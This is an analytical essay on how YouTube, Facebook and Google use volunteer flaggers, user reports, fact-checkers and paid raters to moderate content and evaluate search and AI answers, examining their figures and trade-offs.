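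In November the New York Times and the writer James Bridle drew attention to videos that used familiar cartoon characters to frighten small children. A report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by GBH (2017), described a three-year-old who had watched PAW Patrol characters die in a video on the YouTube Kids app. Some of these videos had millions of views. Flagging relies on viewers who can recognise a violation, and many viewers of these videos could not yet read. Wright (2017) announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that YouTube had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos, and that it would double the number of Trusted Flaggers it worked with in this area.

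Two days later the BBC published a second investigation, *Glitch in YouTube's tool for tracking obscene comments* (Cassin, Subedar and Wendling, 2017). With help from Trusted Flaggers, the reporters had found 28 comments directed at children that clearly broke the rules and submitted them through the public form. Over several weeks YouTube deleted five. It acted on the other 23 only after the BBC sent it a full list, closing all the accounts within 24 hours.

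Sources told the reporters that the form could lose the links people had entered, so moderators saw which account someone had reported but not which comment. YouTube denied any technical fault and said it reviewed the vast majority of flagged content within a day. That claim could be true of the hundreds of thousands of flags it received daily even if this one form worked badly. A hand-picked set of 28 comments cannot establish a failure rate, but the speed of the response to the BBC suggests the company could have acted sooner. The volunteers said that since the August article, staff had handled most of the volunteers' own reports within days. Adidas, Mars, Cadbury and Deutsche Bank withdrew their advertisements over the comments.

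In December, YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that the goal was to have more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might violate its policies in 2018. Some publications reported this as 10,000 new staff. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out that she had not said how many people already did this work, so outsiders could not work out how much review capacity Google was adding. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *YouTube Report 2022*, Google later put its total above 20,000 but would not say how many of them reviewed YouTube videos.

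Some of the reviewers' work went into training the software. Staff had checked nearly two million videos for violent extremism since June. Wojcicki said that assessing the material the software had reviewed and flagged since then would have taken 180,000 people working 40 hours a week. Lev-Ram (2018) reported in *Why Thousands of Human Moderators Won't Fix Toxic Content on Social Media* that in March 2018 YouTube limited moderators to four hours of video review a day to protect their mental health.

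### Volunteers who got deleted channels back

Faster hiring led to new errors. In February 2018, YouTube told Fortune (2018) that newer members of its enforcement teams might misapply some policies and remove videos by mistake. Some of the volunteers it had recruited to find missed violations now spent their time dealing with wrongful removals.

Steve Cronin, one of the creators in Jeffries's article, reviewed supplements meant to improve thinking. YouTube deleted his channel, which had more than 22,000 subscribers, and denied his appeal. When he complained on Reddit and Twitter, an anonymous volunteer called @Contributors_YT asked about his videos, found no violation and took the case to YouTube's staff through a private channel. YouTube restored Cronin's channel the next day. The volunteer took credit, but YouTube didn't confirm it. Publicity may have helped, because Vice had recently written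 about a string of similar deletions.

Another volunteer, Nick, who used the name LightCodeGaming, took up the case of Jonathan Harchick, who had lost more than 30 channels and had tried emails, letters, phone calls and the appeal form. Nick said YouTube had been right about more than 75% of the people who complained to him. He passed the rest to YouTube's staff, about 100 cases in roughly half a year. If his judgment was sound, he saved the staff a good deal of work by screening out unfounded complaints.

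Most of this evidence comes from the volunteers and the people they helped, and nobody published a count of the cases that failed. The arrangement was also unfair to anyone who didn't know to complain on Reddit or Twitter. Volunteers had signed confidentiality agreements, so they could not explain how they had got a channel restored. Still, both creators had already tried the official appeal process without success.

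YouTube paid the volunteers nothing, though it invited them to events with talks, tours and an open bar. Several said they did the work because it made a difference. The volunteers also valued their status and their access to staff, both of which YouTube could withdraw at any time. Jeffries found it odd that a company whose parent had just earned $9.4 billion in a quarter relied on unpaid labour for this work.

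### Why YouTube dropped individuals

LightCodeGaming, a participant in YouTube's Trusted Flagger programme, said on Reddit in 2021 that YouTube was killing the programme for people like him. Tubefilter's *Shifting Focus Within YouTube’s ‘Trusted Flagger’ Program Has Angered Some Participants* reports his complaints that team meetings had stopped in 2018 and that staff now took months to review reports. In February 2021, YouTube had told members that it was withdrawing some important tools. By his count, about 12 individuals had reported 9.5 million videos over four years, while some 200 NGOs had reported 157,437 and 70 government agencies had reported 700.

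That works out at more than 500 reports per person every day for four years, which would be possible only with bulk tools. But the number of individuals is uncertain because he could count only those he knew of. In 2019, YouTube also reclassified some Trusted Flaggers from NGOs to individuals in its statistics. His figures cover only the number of reports, not how many were right or how much harm the videos would have done.

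YouTube closed its Trusted Flagger programme to individuals on 27 May 2022. Saliou (2022), in *YouTube closes its fast-track content flagging program to individuals*, had noticed the change in YouTube's published rules a month earlier. A spokesman told Tubefilter, in *YouTube is axing all individual volunteers from its Trusted Flagger program*, that automated flagging had improved and had first detected 92% of the videos removed in the last quarter of 2021. The company wanted to focus on organisations with deep knowledge of fields such as misinformation and hate speech.

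Individual Trusted Flaggers were the first to detect about 14% of removed videos at the end of 2017, but only 0.86% in the second quarter of 2021, and most of those were spam. Spammers tend to post the same material repeatedly, which makes it easier for software to detect. A few thousand reports from a child-protection charity may well prevent more harm than a million reports of spam.

The 92% is a share of the videos YouTube removed. It leaves out violations that nobody caught, so it cannot show that software had made the volunteers unnecessary. Suppose software is the first to detect 92 of every 100 removed videos and people detect the other eight. If people stopped flagging and nothing else changed, YouTube would remove eight fewer bad videos, but the software's share would rise to 100%.

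The volunteers' small share, 0.86%, may partly reflect how YouTube had treated them. A report leads to a removal only if staff review it, and by 2021 the volunteers were waiting months for reviews and losing their tools, and some had given up.

YouTube's published estimate of the violations it misses cannot settle the matter either. It leaves out spam, which made up most of what the individual flaggers found in 2021, and it covers only videos, so it also leaves out the predatory comments that the BBC's sources had reported. A better test would have been to withhold the volunteers' non-urgent flags from staff for a few weeks, then check how many of the flagged videos the software had found by itself. Software that detects violations also doesn't help someone like Cronin, whose problem was a wrongful removal. YouTube invited the departing flaggers to join Contributors, where they could raise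 flagging issues with its community managers.

The organisations don't seem to have filled the gap. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, in one quarter after the change they were first to detect 63,797 removed videos, and government agencies detected one. NGOs had detected 63,938 in the last quarter of 2017, although the reclassification makes the comparison inexact.

In June 2023 YouTube renamed the scheme the Priority Flagger programme to avoid confusion with the trusted flaggers that European regulators appoint. Google says that admission is by invitation. Only NGOs and government agencies are eligible. YouTube looks for expertise in at least one area of its rules and a record of frequent, accurate flagging, and may look more closely at organisations from countries with a history of suppressing speech. Members attend a training session, sign a confidentiality agreement and report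 through a dedicated web form. They can see what staff decide, and YouTube can remove those who report too little. Individuals can still flag videos, but their flags no longer get priority, however good their record.

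## Facebook: user reports, trust ratings and paid community reviewers

YouTube chose its Trusted Flaggers based on their record of past reports and told them they had been chosen. Facebook also began weighting reports by each user's record, but it didn't tell users, and it relied on professional fact-checkers to determine whose reports had been right.

### Scoring the people who report false news

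In November 2016 Zuckerberg called it "crazy" to think that false news on Facebook had influenced the US election. A month later the company announced a series of measures against false news (Ortutay, 2017, *Facebook ramps up its response to violent videos*). Users had been able to report a post as false news since January 2015. Facebook now made this easier and began passing reported posts to outside fact-checkers. According to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors*, it left the vetting of these organisations to the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school, to avoid decisions that might look biased.

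Lead Stories, one of the fact-checking organisations that Facebook paid, explains in *Fact Check* (2020) that fact-checkers received a list of posts that users or software had marked as possibly false, and chose which to examine. If they rated a post false, altered or partly false, Facebook labelled it and showed it lower in people's feeds. They could not rate opinion or politicians' speech. Even at the end of 2020, only ten organisations did this work in the United States, so it mattered a great deal which posts they saw first.

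Many user reports were unhelpful. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the Washington Post that it was "not uncommon" for people to report a story because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. Facebook had therefore spent a year developing a trustworthiness score between zero and one for users, according to *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, which carried the interview in the South China Morning Post in August 2018.

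Users who repeatedly reported accurate stories as false had their scores lowered towards zero, though they had no way of knowing it. If fact-checkers had confirmed a user's earlier reports, Facebook gave the next one more weight. The company did not publish its formula, but a simple version shows the effect. Suppose a user's score is the share of their past reports that fact-checkers upheld, and Facebook ranks posts by adding up the scores of everyone who reported them. A post reported by three users who score 0.8 gets a total of 2.4, so it ranks above a post reported by twenty users who score 0.1, which gets 2.0. A group that reports everything in a newspaper it dislikes loses influence as fact-checkers reject its reports.

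Facebook could learn about a user only from stories that fact-checkers had rated. They rated few, so many users must have had almost no record, like the one-time flaggers on YouTube. A low score could also perpetuate itself, because if Facebook moves someone's reports down the list, fact-checkers are less likely to examine them and the user gets fewer chances to be proved right. Tschiatschek and colleagues' Detective algorithm avoids this by using some of the expert's time to learn about users, but it isn't known whether Facebook did anything similar.

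Facebook said the Post was "just plain wrong" to describe an overall reputation score, according to the AFP report *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018). It said the number measured only how reliable a person's reports of false news were, and was one of many signals for deciding what fact-checkers should see first. The two accounts are closer than the denial suggests, since both describe a score from zero to one and Lyons said in the Post's own article that no single reputation score existed. How widely Facebook used the number remained in dispute. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it’s top secret* (2018) raised the question of whether a low score might also limit the reach of a user's own posts, and predicted that outsiders would never find out.

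There is a case for keeping the formula secret, because a user who knew it could build up a good record by reporting obvious hoaxes and then use that record against a chosen target. But secrecy kept users from contesting a score they thought unfair. Facebook also did not show that the scores worked, for instance by publishing whether fact-checkers found more false stories near the top of the list than before.

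### The Cleveland murder video

Rating the trustworthiness of users who report content helps only when somebody reports it. On 16 April 2017 Steve Stephens filmed himself killing 74-year-old Robert Godwin Sr. in Cleveland, Ohio, and put the video on Facebook. Justin Osofsky, then Facebook's vice president for global operations, published a timeline in Pacific time (*Community Standards and Reporting*).

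| Time | Event | Minutes after the murder video went up |
|---|---|---|
| 11:09 | Stephens uploads a video announcing that he means to kill | −2 |
| 11:11 | He uploads the video of the shooting | 0 |
| 11:22 | He starts to confess in a live broadcast | 11 |
| 11:27 | The broadcast ends, and a first report of it arrives shortly after | 16 |
| 12:59 | A first user reports the murder video | 108 |
| 1:22 | Facebook disables his account, and all three videos disappear | 131 |

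By this account, the murder video was public for two hours and 11 minutes, and nobody reported it for the first hour and 48 minutes. Facebook then took 23 minutes to act. The delay was long enough for thousands of people to watch and share the video, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. Some of them may have assumed somebody else had already reported it, as one would expect if reporting is a public good.

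However, the 23-minute figure makes Facebook's response look faster than it was. Someone had reported the live confession soon after 11:27, and Osofsky acknowledged that the account stayed up for two hours after the first report of any kind. A reviewer who opened that report promptly could have found the murder video on the same account, more than an hour before anyone flagged it. Both slow review and the lack of reports were therefore part of the problem.

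Osofsky had written that nobody reported the first video, but five days after the murder Facebook said it had discovered additional reports, including some about that video. Facebook didn't say when they came in, except that none came before the killing, so the murder video may have gone unreported for less than 108 minutes. User reports would almost certainly not have saved Godwin, because Stephens posted his threat only two minutes before the footage of the shooting.

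Later that month a man in Thailand broadcast the killing of his daughter, and the video stayed up for about 24 hours. On 3 May Zuckerberg announced that Facebook, which had 4,500 reviewers, would hire 3,000 more over the next year. He also promised to make problems simpler to report and violations faster for reviewers to judge (Cooney, 2017, *Facebook to hire 3,000 more content reviewers after spate of violent videos*). Users were sending millions of reports a week. For every million reports, the new hires would cut the average load from 222 per reviewer to 133.

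Quartz doubted that another 3,000 reviewers could make a meaningful difference on a site used by about a quarter of the world's population. The Harvard Law Review's *Dispute Systems Design* (2018) objected that reviewers saw a live video only after a user had flagged it, so extra staff could shorten the wait for review but not the wait for a flag. To get flags sooner, more users would have to watch traumatic material and report it. The Cleveland timeline supports this for the murder video, where the wait for a flag made up more than four-fifths of the delay, but not for the confession, which a user reported almost at once.

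### Unpaid work and exposure to harm

Sarah T. Roberts, whom Mateos-Garcia quoted, objected to both the unpaid labour of flagging and the exposure to horror that comes with it. *Until A.I. replaces us, we all work for Facebook*, in Maclean's, made a broader point about labour: no hidden moderator watches live video before the public does, and users do that job themselves.

Roberts's research on paid moderators gives a reason to take the exposure seriously. In UCLA's *Who watches out for the watchers*, she described one moderator who had begun to drink heavily and could not talk about his work because of a confidentiality agreement. Another pushed his partner away in an intimate moment because he had remembered an image from work. Some firms give their moderators breaks and access to psychologists, but a user who comes across a murder in their feed has no such support and no warning. The comparison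 is limited because moderators see this material day after day, while most users see it rarely.

The best reply is that flagging doesn't cause the exposure. The viewer has already seen the video, and a report that takes a few seconds may spare thousands of others. Facebook could protect the first viewers only by checking videos before anyone saw them, which was impractical in 2017, according to the article carried by MacSurfer. Software could not yet recognise a murder, people uploaded too much for staff to watch, and users who had to wait for approval would post elsewhere. Delaying live broadcasts would help only if somebody watched during the delay. Live video had also served the public in 2016, when Philando Castile's girlfriend broadcast the aftermath of his shooting by police.

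That is a better defense of the button than of the decision to launch live video without enough people to respond to reports. Benjamin Burroughs, a professor of emerging media, told Ortutay that if Facebook had not considered that crimes would appear in live streams, it had not done enough research. The company could afford more reviewers, having earned $3.06 billion in the first three months of 2017.

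Flags can also reduce later exposure by helping to train software. In March 2017 Facebook began testing a system trained on posts that people had reported for signs of suicide. The system could send similar posts to staff before anyone reported them. Zuckerberg had said the previous autumn that half of all flags already came from software. According to Silver (2018), in *Hard Questions*, the company's tools were removing some material before anyone saw it by July 2018. This benefits later users, but it also benefits Facebook, which gets some of its training examples from people who were upset by what they saw.

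The labour is probably worth little in money. The best-known estimate concerns the volunteers who run Reddit's discussion boards. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) used activity logs to estimate that these moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth $3.4 million a year at the typical US wage for comparable work. They make decisions and return to the job daily, so their work is much closer to a paid moderator's than flagging a post is. If a Facebook report takes 30 seconds and an hour is worth $20, every million weekly reports would represent about $8.7 million of labour a year, which is small beside Facebook's profits. Paying users for each report would also bring back the incentive to file bad ones. Exposure is the more serious complaint, and faster review would reduce it more than a fee would.

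### Asking users which outlets they trust

Facebook next used lay judgment to assess news outlets. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the company would survey its users about the outlets and use the answers to rank news, a task that did not require anyone to view upsetting material. The questionnaire, which BuzzFeed News published, had two questions, which were whether people recognised a website and how much they trusted it, from "entirely" to "not at all".

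Facebook left out respondents who did not know an outlet and calculated what share of the rest trusted it. Zuckerberg said this would not change how much news people saw, only the balance between outlets. He told journalists that by May Facebook was already using the results to raise some publishers in the feed and lower others, and that he intended to strengthen the effect. The survey was part of the publisher trust score that Columbia Journalism Review mentioned.

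Facebook chose whom to survey, which made the survey harder to manipulate than the report button. A political group can tell its members to report a newspaper, but it can't easily get them into a survey sample. The result also applied to everything an outlet published, so Facebook could use it on a new story before anyone had checked it. But this would also help false stories from trusted newspapers and hurt accurate ones from distrusted sites.

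Zuckerberg wanted to favour outlets that people trusted even if they did not follow them, but the formula could also favour outlets that only their own readers trusted. If 5% of users knew a partisan site and 80% of them trusted it, while 90% knew a national broadcaster and 50% of them trusted it, the site would score higher, because most of the people who might distrust it had never heard of it. To find broad trust, Facebook would have to check whether people with different reading habits agreed. Researchers have since run experiments to test how well laypeople's trust in outlets matches the judgment of professionals.

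### Paid laypeople between the software and the fact-checkers

Critics also said that Facebook was too slow to identify false stories. In December 2019, Facebook announced a US pilot in which laypeople would research doubtful posts before fact-checkers took them up. Silverman described the procedure in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*.

1. Software picks out a post that may be false. It might notice that commenters express disbelief, or that the page sharing the post has spread misinformation before.
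2. Facebook sends the post to several community reviewers, who each identify its main claim.
3. The reviewers search for other sources that support or contradict the claim.
4. Fact-checkers see the group's collective assessment and use it to help decide which posts to examine.
5. A fact-checker investigates and rates the post. Only this rating can reduce its reach.

Silverman's example was a post announcing a celebrity's death. If reviewers find no other report of it, or find that the celebrity is due to perform later that day, they mark the claim as not corroborated. This works well for an obvious hoax about somebody famous, since many outlets would cover a real death. It works less well for breaking news or a local newspaper's exclusive, which may be true even if nobody else has reported it yet. A fact-checker can tell the difference by phoning people or checking documents, and the reviewers'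 web searches could not replace that work.

Appen, a data company, recruited and managed the reviewers, who were part-time contractors. According to Poynter (2019), Appen paid them for their time rather than per post, so they had no reason to rush or to call more posts false. They had to pass a background check. Facebook said it would audit their work continually, but it would not say how many reviewers there were.

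Facebook deliberately chose people without expertise. It wanted them to find what an average user would find by searching, Axios reported, and it had consulted academics including David Rand of MIT and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan. MIT Technology Review objected that Facebook was relying on low-paid amateurs instead of hiring experts, and mocked the plan to match the panel to Facebook's US users "as if objective truth is a question of demographic balance".

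This criticism is partly unfair. In Condorcet's theorem, a group gains accuracy when its members' errors are independent, and people of different ages and politics are less likely to share a blind spot. Experts also made the final decision. The polling company YouGov, which checked the panel for Facebook, found that it reflected US users' range of political views and that its judgments matched what most users would conclude. This is evidence that the panel resembled other users, but if most users believe a false claim, a panel that matches them will believe it too. A better test would have compared the reviewers' findings with fact-checkers' ratings of the same posts.

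Facebook discussed the idea with fact-checkers in several countries during 2019, including at their annual conference in Cape Town. Bias was the concern that came up, and the company accepted that it needed to make sure the reviewers were not biased. Its safeguards were YouGov's study and the use of several reviewers for each post. Even without a vote on the rating, a biased panel could do harm by steering fact-checkers towards one side's posts and leaving the other side's unexamined.

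In November 2020 a LinkedIn post quoted an anonymous person who claimed to have worked for Appen as a Facebook fact-checker and to have been told to ignore left-leaning posts. Lead Stories rejected the story, pointing out that Appen's contractors did not fact-check anything and that Facebook's selection criteria did not include ideology. Its evidence about the selection criteria came largely from Facebook, which was also its client, so the rebuttal is better evidence of how the system was meant to work than of what reviewers did in practice.

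Facebook was still describing the scheme as active in December 2020. It had promised to evaluate the pilot through its own research, academics and feedback from fact-checkers, and had said it might expand the scheme worldwide. It doesn't seem to have published any results or announced that the scheme had ended. The scheme lost its purpose in the United States in 2025 at the latest, when Meta stopped using the fact-checkers who were supposed to receive the reviewers' research.

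### Eleven to twenty clicks

Zuckerberg had promised simpler reporting, and in Europe the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content and to complain about moderation decisions. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta complied, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported that Meta denied breaking the law.

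Users had needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the form for illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The form asked for a legal explanation and urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting, which the Commission called emotionally manipulative. Users appealing a decision could not explain why they thought it was wrong or attach evidence. Such an appeal shows the company that somebody is unhappy but leaves out most of what they know, and that knowledge was Shavell's reason for allowing appeals.

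The case ended without a final ruling on whether Meta had broken these rules. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted promises from Meta and made them legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the form within two clicks and choose from common categories such as fraud. Meta will fill in the web address and the user's name for logged-in users, and will drop the advice about lawyers. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

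By making these commitments, Meta avoided a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*. They were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the law, a spokesperson said in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and disinformation.

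An easier form should bring in more reports, but it could make them more or less accurate. Twenty clicks deter both people who report on a whim and people who have seen something illegal but have only a minute to spare, while organised groups with a grudge may persist. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes. It could show their effect by publishing how many reports it received, and what share it upheld, before and after.

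## Google: search raters, feedback links and the Map Maker failure

Facebook's trust survey was hard to manipulate because the company chose whom to ask. Google also chooses which search results its paid quality raters score. The raters all work for outside vendors and follow a public manual, now 182 pages long. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the manual, puts their number at about 16,000, some 7,000 of them in North America. Google doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

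Raters mainly test changes to the ranking software before Google launches them. In 2023 Google ran 719,326 search quality tests and launched 4,781 changes, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. In 2016 it ran 130,336 tests and launched 1,653 changes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*. Tests per launch roughly doubled over that period, from 79 to 150.

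Mateos-Garcia expected the cost of supervision to rise with the number of automated decisions. Google largely avoids this by having raters check changes to the algorithm. A sample of a few hundred searches gives about the same precision whether people make a million searches a day or several billion, so the raters' workload depends on how many changes Google's engineers want to test.

### Two scores for one result

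Raters have to pass a test on the manual before they start. They also need to know the language and the area they work in, because Google wants them to judge on behalf of the people who live there. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) tell them not to base their ratings on their own opinions, religious beliefs or politics.

A rater gives each result two scores. The first, Page Quality, measures how well a page achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. A page with a harmful or deceptive purpose automatically gets Lowest. For any other page, the rater considers the effort behind it, the reputation of the site and the author, and whether the content is accurate and safe to rely on. Standards are stricter for subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm.

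Needs Met measures how useful a page is for a particular search, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. In Google's example, someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman" and gets a page about the Turkish city of that name. Even an excellent page about the city would get Fails to Meet, because almost nobody in California who types that word is looking for the city.

### One side-by-side comparison

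Raters also compare two versions of a results page, a method Google (2008) described in its early posts on search quality. Suppose engineers want to give more weight to signs that a site is authoritative. They draw a sample of 300 searches, including one about whether the Holocaust happened. For that search, the current software ranks a Holocaust-denial site first and a museum second, while the new version ranks the museum first and an encyclopedia second.

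The rater starts with the searcher's intent, which is to find out whether a historical event took place. The denial site may use the same words as the search, so software could easily take it for a good match. But the site misleads readers and harms a group of people, so it gets Lowest for Page Quality. It also fails on Needs Met because an answer to a factual question has to be accurate. The museum's page scores well on both, although Google reserves Fully Meets for searches with one specific target, such as a particular website. The rater prefers the new version and explains why.

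The new version may do worse on other searches in the sample. A search for a small band, for example, might now rank a newspaper article above the band's own site. Suppose raters prefer the new version on 130 searches, prefer the old one on 90 and see no difference on 80. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

Besides asking raters which results they prefer, Google usually tries a change on about 0.1% of users and compares their clicks and abandoned searches with those of a control group. Engineers and analysts then decide whether to launch the change. A shocking headline can attract clicks even if the page is false, so Google also needs raters to read the page and judge whether it deserves its place in the results.

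### How ratings reach the ranking

Google has long said that ratings don't directly affect rankings. No single rating changes a page's position, but Google uses the ratings to test proposed changes and, according to its overview, to give its systems positive and negative examples of search results.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google describes two ranking models, RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT, that rely on search logs and on scores from human raters. Hobo Web's *DOJ v. Google Disclosure* quotes the passage and argues that this practice departs from the spirit of Google's public statements. That seems fair. Although one hostile rater cannot hurt a site's ranking, the raters' combined scores help determine the rank of pages that none of them has seen.

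A mistake in the manual would therefore mislead all the raters at once, as shared evidence can mislead the jurors in Dietrich and List's model.

### The searches that a sample misses

In December 2016 Google drew criticism because its search results included pages denying the Holocaust. Over the following months it also faced questions about offensive predictions in Autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a search. A third problem was false or offensive text in featured snippets, the boxes at the top of the results that answer a search with an extract from a web page. A false snippet can do more harm than an ordinary bad result because a reader may accept it and look no further.

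Ben Gomes, who had worked on Search since 1999, responded in an April 2017 Google post that about 0.25% of queries in daily traffic had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. He did not explain how Google had measured this. Gomes also said that people made trillions of searches a year. At two trillion, 0.25% would be nearly 14 million searches a day.

Random samples often miss problems this rare. A sample of 300 searches would contain fewer than one affected search on average, and 47% of such samples would contain none. The problems would also be hard to see in Google's overall measure of quality. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023 that the company combines ratings into an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100. If every search counts equally, the score would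 fall by only a quarter of a point even if all the affected searches went from perfect to worthless. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point.

Once somebody has noticed that a particular kind of search goes wrong, Google can draw a sample of those searches. In March 2017 it gave raters more detailed examples of pages to mark down, including hoaxes, unsupported conspiracy theories and offensive results that the searcher had not asked for. Under the same principle, the current rater manual accepts hateful or violent results only when the wording of a search clearly asks for them and has no other reasonable meaning. In 2017 Google also adjusted its ranking signals to favour authoritative pages.

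To find out about errors sooner, Google made it easier to report Autocomplete predictions and featured snippets. Users could click a line of text near the predictions to open a box and report them as, for example, hateful or violent (Fortune, 2017). A new form for snippets let people report inaccurate answers, such as a snippet about creationism in response to a question about evolution.

Gomes said only that Google planned to use the feedback to help improve its algorithms. The company doesn't seem to have published how many reports it received, how many were right or what it changed in response. It also doesn't seem to have updated the 0.25% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the measures worked.

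Google has since said that when users report an error in an AI-written answer, staff review the feedback to decide whether action is "needed or feasible" and pass it on to product teams in aggregate. Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (2026) reports that site owners can now comment on a major ranking update, but that Google considers their submissions as a whole and makes no manual changes to the ranking of individual pages. Pooling feedback reduces the incentive for coordinated false reporting, since false reports about a rival's page won't directly lower its ranking. But it also gives honest users less reason to report errors, because the errors may not be fixed soon.

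### Map Maker

Google had gone much further with its maps, letting members of the public edit them in Map Maker and approve one another's edits. Ahmed (2011), who led the tool's community team, pointed users to a guide on becoming a Reviewer and tracking changes in their region. Software approved some edits automatically.

In the spring of 2015, a drawing of Google's Android robot urinating on Apple's logo appeared on Google Maps. In a forum post, Pavithra Kanakarajan of the Map Maker team said that spam attacks had been escalating for months and that the prank was the work of "a strong user in our community". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Takes Down Map Maker After Embarrassing Google Maps Hacks* (2015) quotes the post. Google suspended both automatic and user approval of edits worldwide.

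Every edit then had to wait for a manual check. Kanakarajan wrote, as quoted by Business Insider India, that new edits were going into "a backlog that is growing very fast" and that it was unfair to let people keep spending time on them. Google therefore disabled editing in all countries from 12 May, according to Techaeris' *Google Maps Prank Leads To Temporary Shutdown Of Map Maker Program* (2015). It reopened the tool in six countries on 10 August and in another 45 later, with selected regional leads to review edits. In 2017 it closed Map Maker permanently and said many of the tool's features were moving into Google Maps, according to The Map Room's *Google Map Maker Is Now Closed*.

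The backlog shows how much work the volunteers and the software had been doing. Choosing people by their record, as YouTube did with its Trusted Flaggers, has a limit that the prank exposed. A good record is evidence that someone can edit well, but they may still use their standing for a joke. A Trusted Flagger who turned hostile still had to get past YouTube's staff, while a Map Maker edit could reach the public map without staff seeing it.

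| | Search raters | Feedback links | Map Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the item | Google | The user | The user |
| Preparation | Manual and test | None | For reviewers, experience with the tool |
| Effect of one answer | Almost none on any page | No promised change | Could change the public map |
| Errors likely to slip through | Rare ones | Those nobody notices or reports | Vandalism by trusted users |

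A rater who wanted to hurt a competitor would have to wait for Google to assign a search that returned the competitor's page, and even then their rating would be only one of several. A Map Maker user could find the competitor's street on the map and edit it right away. But volunteers who choose their own items also contribute knowledge that Google wouldn't think to ask for. Someone who walks down a road every morning can correct the map the day it closes, whereas a rater in another city would have no reason to doubt the map.

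Google Maps now uses elements of both designs, since the public still contributes and evaluators check a sample of the software's decisions.

### Raters and AI-written answers

Raters' work has changed as Google answers more questions itself. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) reported that AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, appeared on about 80% of Google searches. Google added three examples of these summaries to the raters' manual in September 2025. Haynes (2025) noted that one shows an answer that only slightly meets the user's needs and the other two show answers that fail to meet them.

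Other contractors rate AI Overviews and Google's chatbot Gemini through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. One described her job to the Guardian, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces part of the report. She saw a prompt and two possible responses, chose the one that better followed the guidelines and rated any violations. This is again a side-by-side comparison, but the text was new and had no author or reputation to look up.

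According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told GlobalLogic in December 2024 that raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Instead, they should rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. One contractor objected that skipping had let Google pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also assess style and format. A layperson can do that, and the note would let Google discount the rest of the rating. But a well-written, false medical answer could still earn good marks for style without anyone qualified checking the medicine.

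Time pressure may make this worse. Another rater told the Guardian that tighter time limits made her doubt the quality of her work. In May 2023 a worker at Appen, which also recruited Facebook's community reviewers, warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". These are workers' accounts, not measured error rates, but an hourly wage does little to encourage care if raters have too few minutes for each task.

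In August 2025 more than 200 contractors lost their work on Google's AI products in at least two rounds of layoffs. Many were "super raters", often with master's degrees or doctorates. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, said that GlobalLogic paid raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms got $18 to $22 for the same work, according to Gulf News' *Google mass layoff*. Some contractors filed complaints with the US labour board, alleging retaliation for organising. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the contractors and were responsible for their working conditions, Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports. Yet Google decides much of what the work involves through its instructions, including which prompts a rater may skip.

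Some of these workers believed they had been training their replacements. Particle News' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that internal documents seen by Wired indicated an effort to use human raters' data to automate rating. That doesn't establish that software caused the layoffs. One contractor who asked for a reason was told only that the project was ramping down. The layoffs also reveal little about the 16,000 search raters, a much larger workforce.

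Google now uses both software and people to check its AI answers, according to documentation summarised in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). Automated evaluations test whether individual claims match the model's source material and the linked pages. Before a significant change, human evaluators also assess samples of answers and their links. Software can check far more claims than people can, but an answer that repeats a mistake from its source would pass the matching test. Google also compares answers with other reliable sources before showing them, which should catch some of these mistakes. To catch the rest, human evaluators would need to know the subject or have enough time to look it up.

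## What enforcement figures and appeals show about human review

In March 2020 YouTube closed moderation offices because of the pandemic, and the remaining reviewers could not check every video its software flagged. The company could remove only what people had time to review, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had checked. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Because YouTube lost reviewers suddenly, and for reasons unrelated to their performance, the next quarter's figures serve as a natural experiment on the effect of human review.

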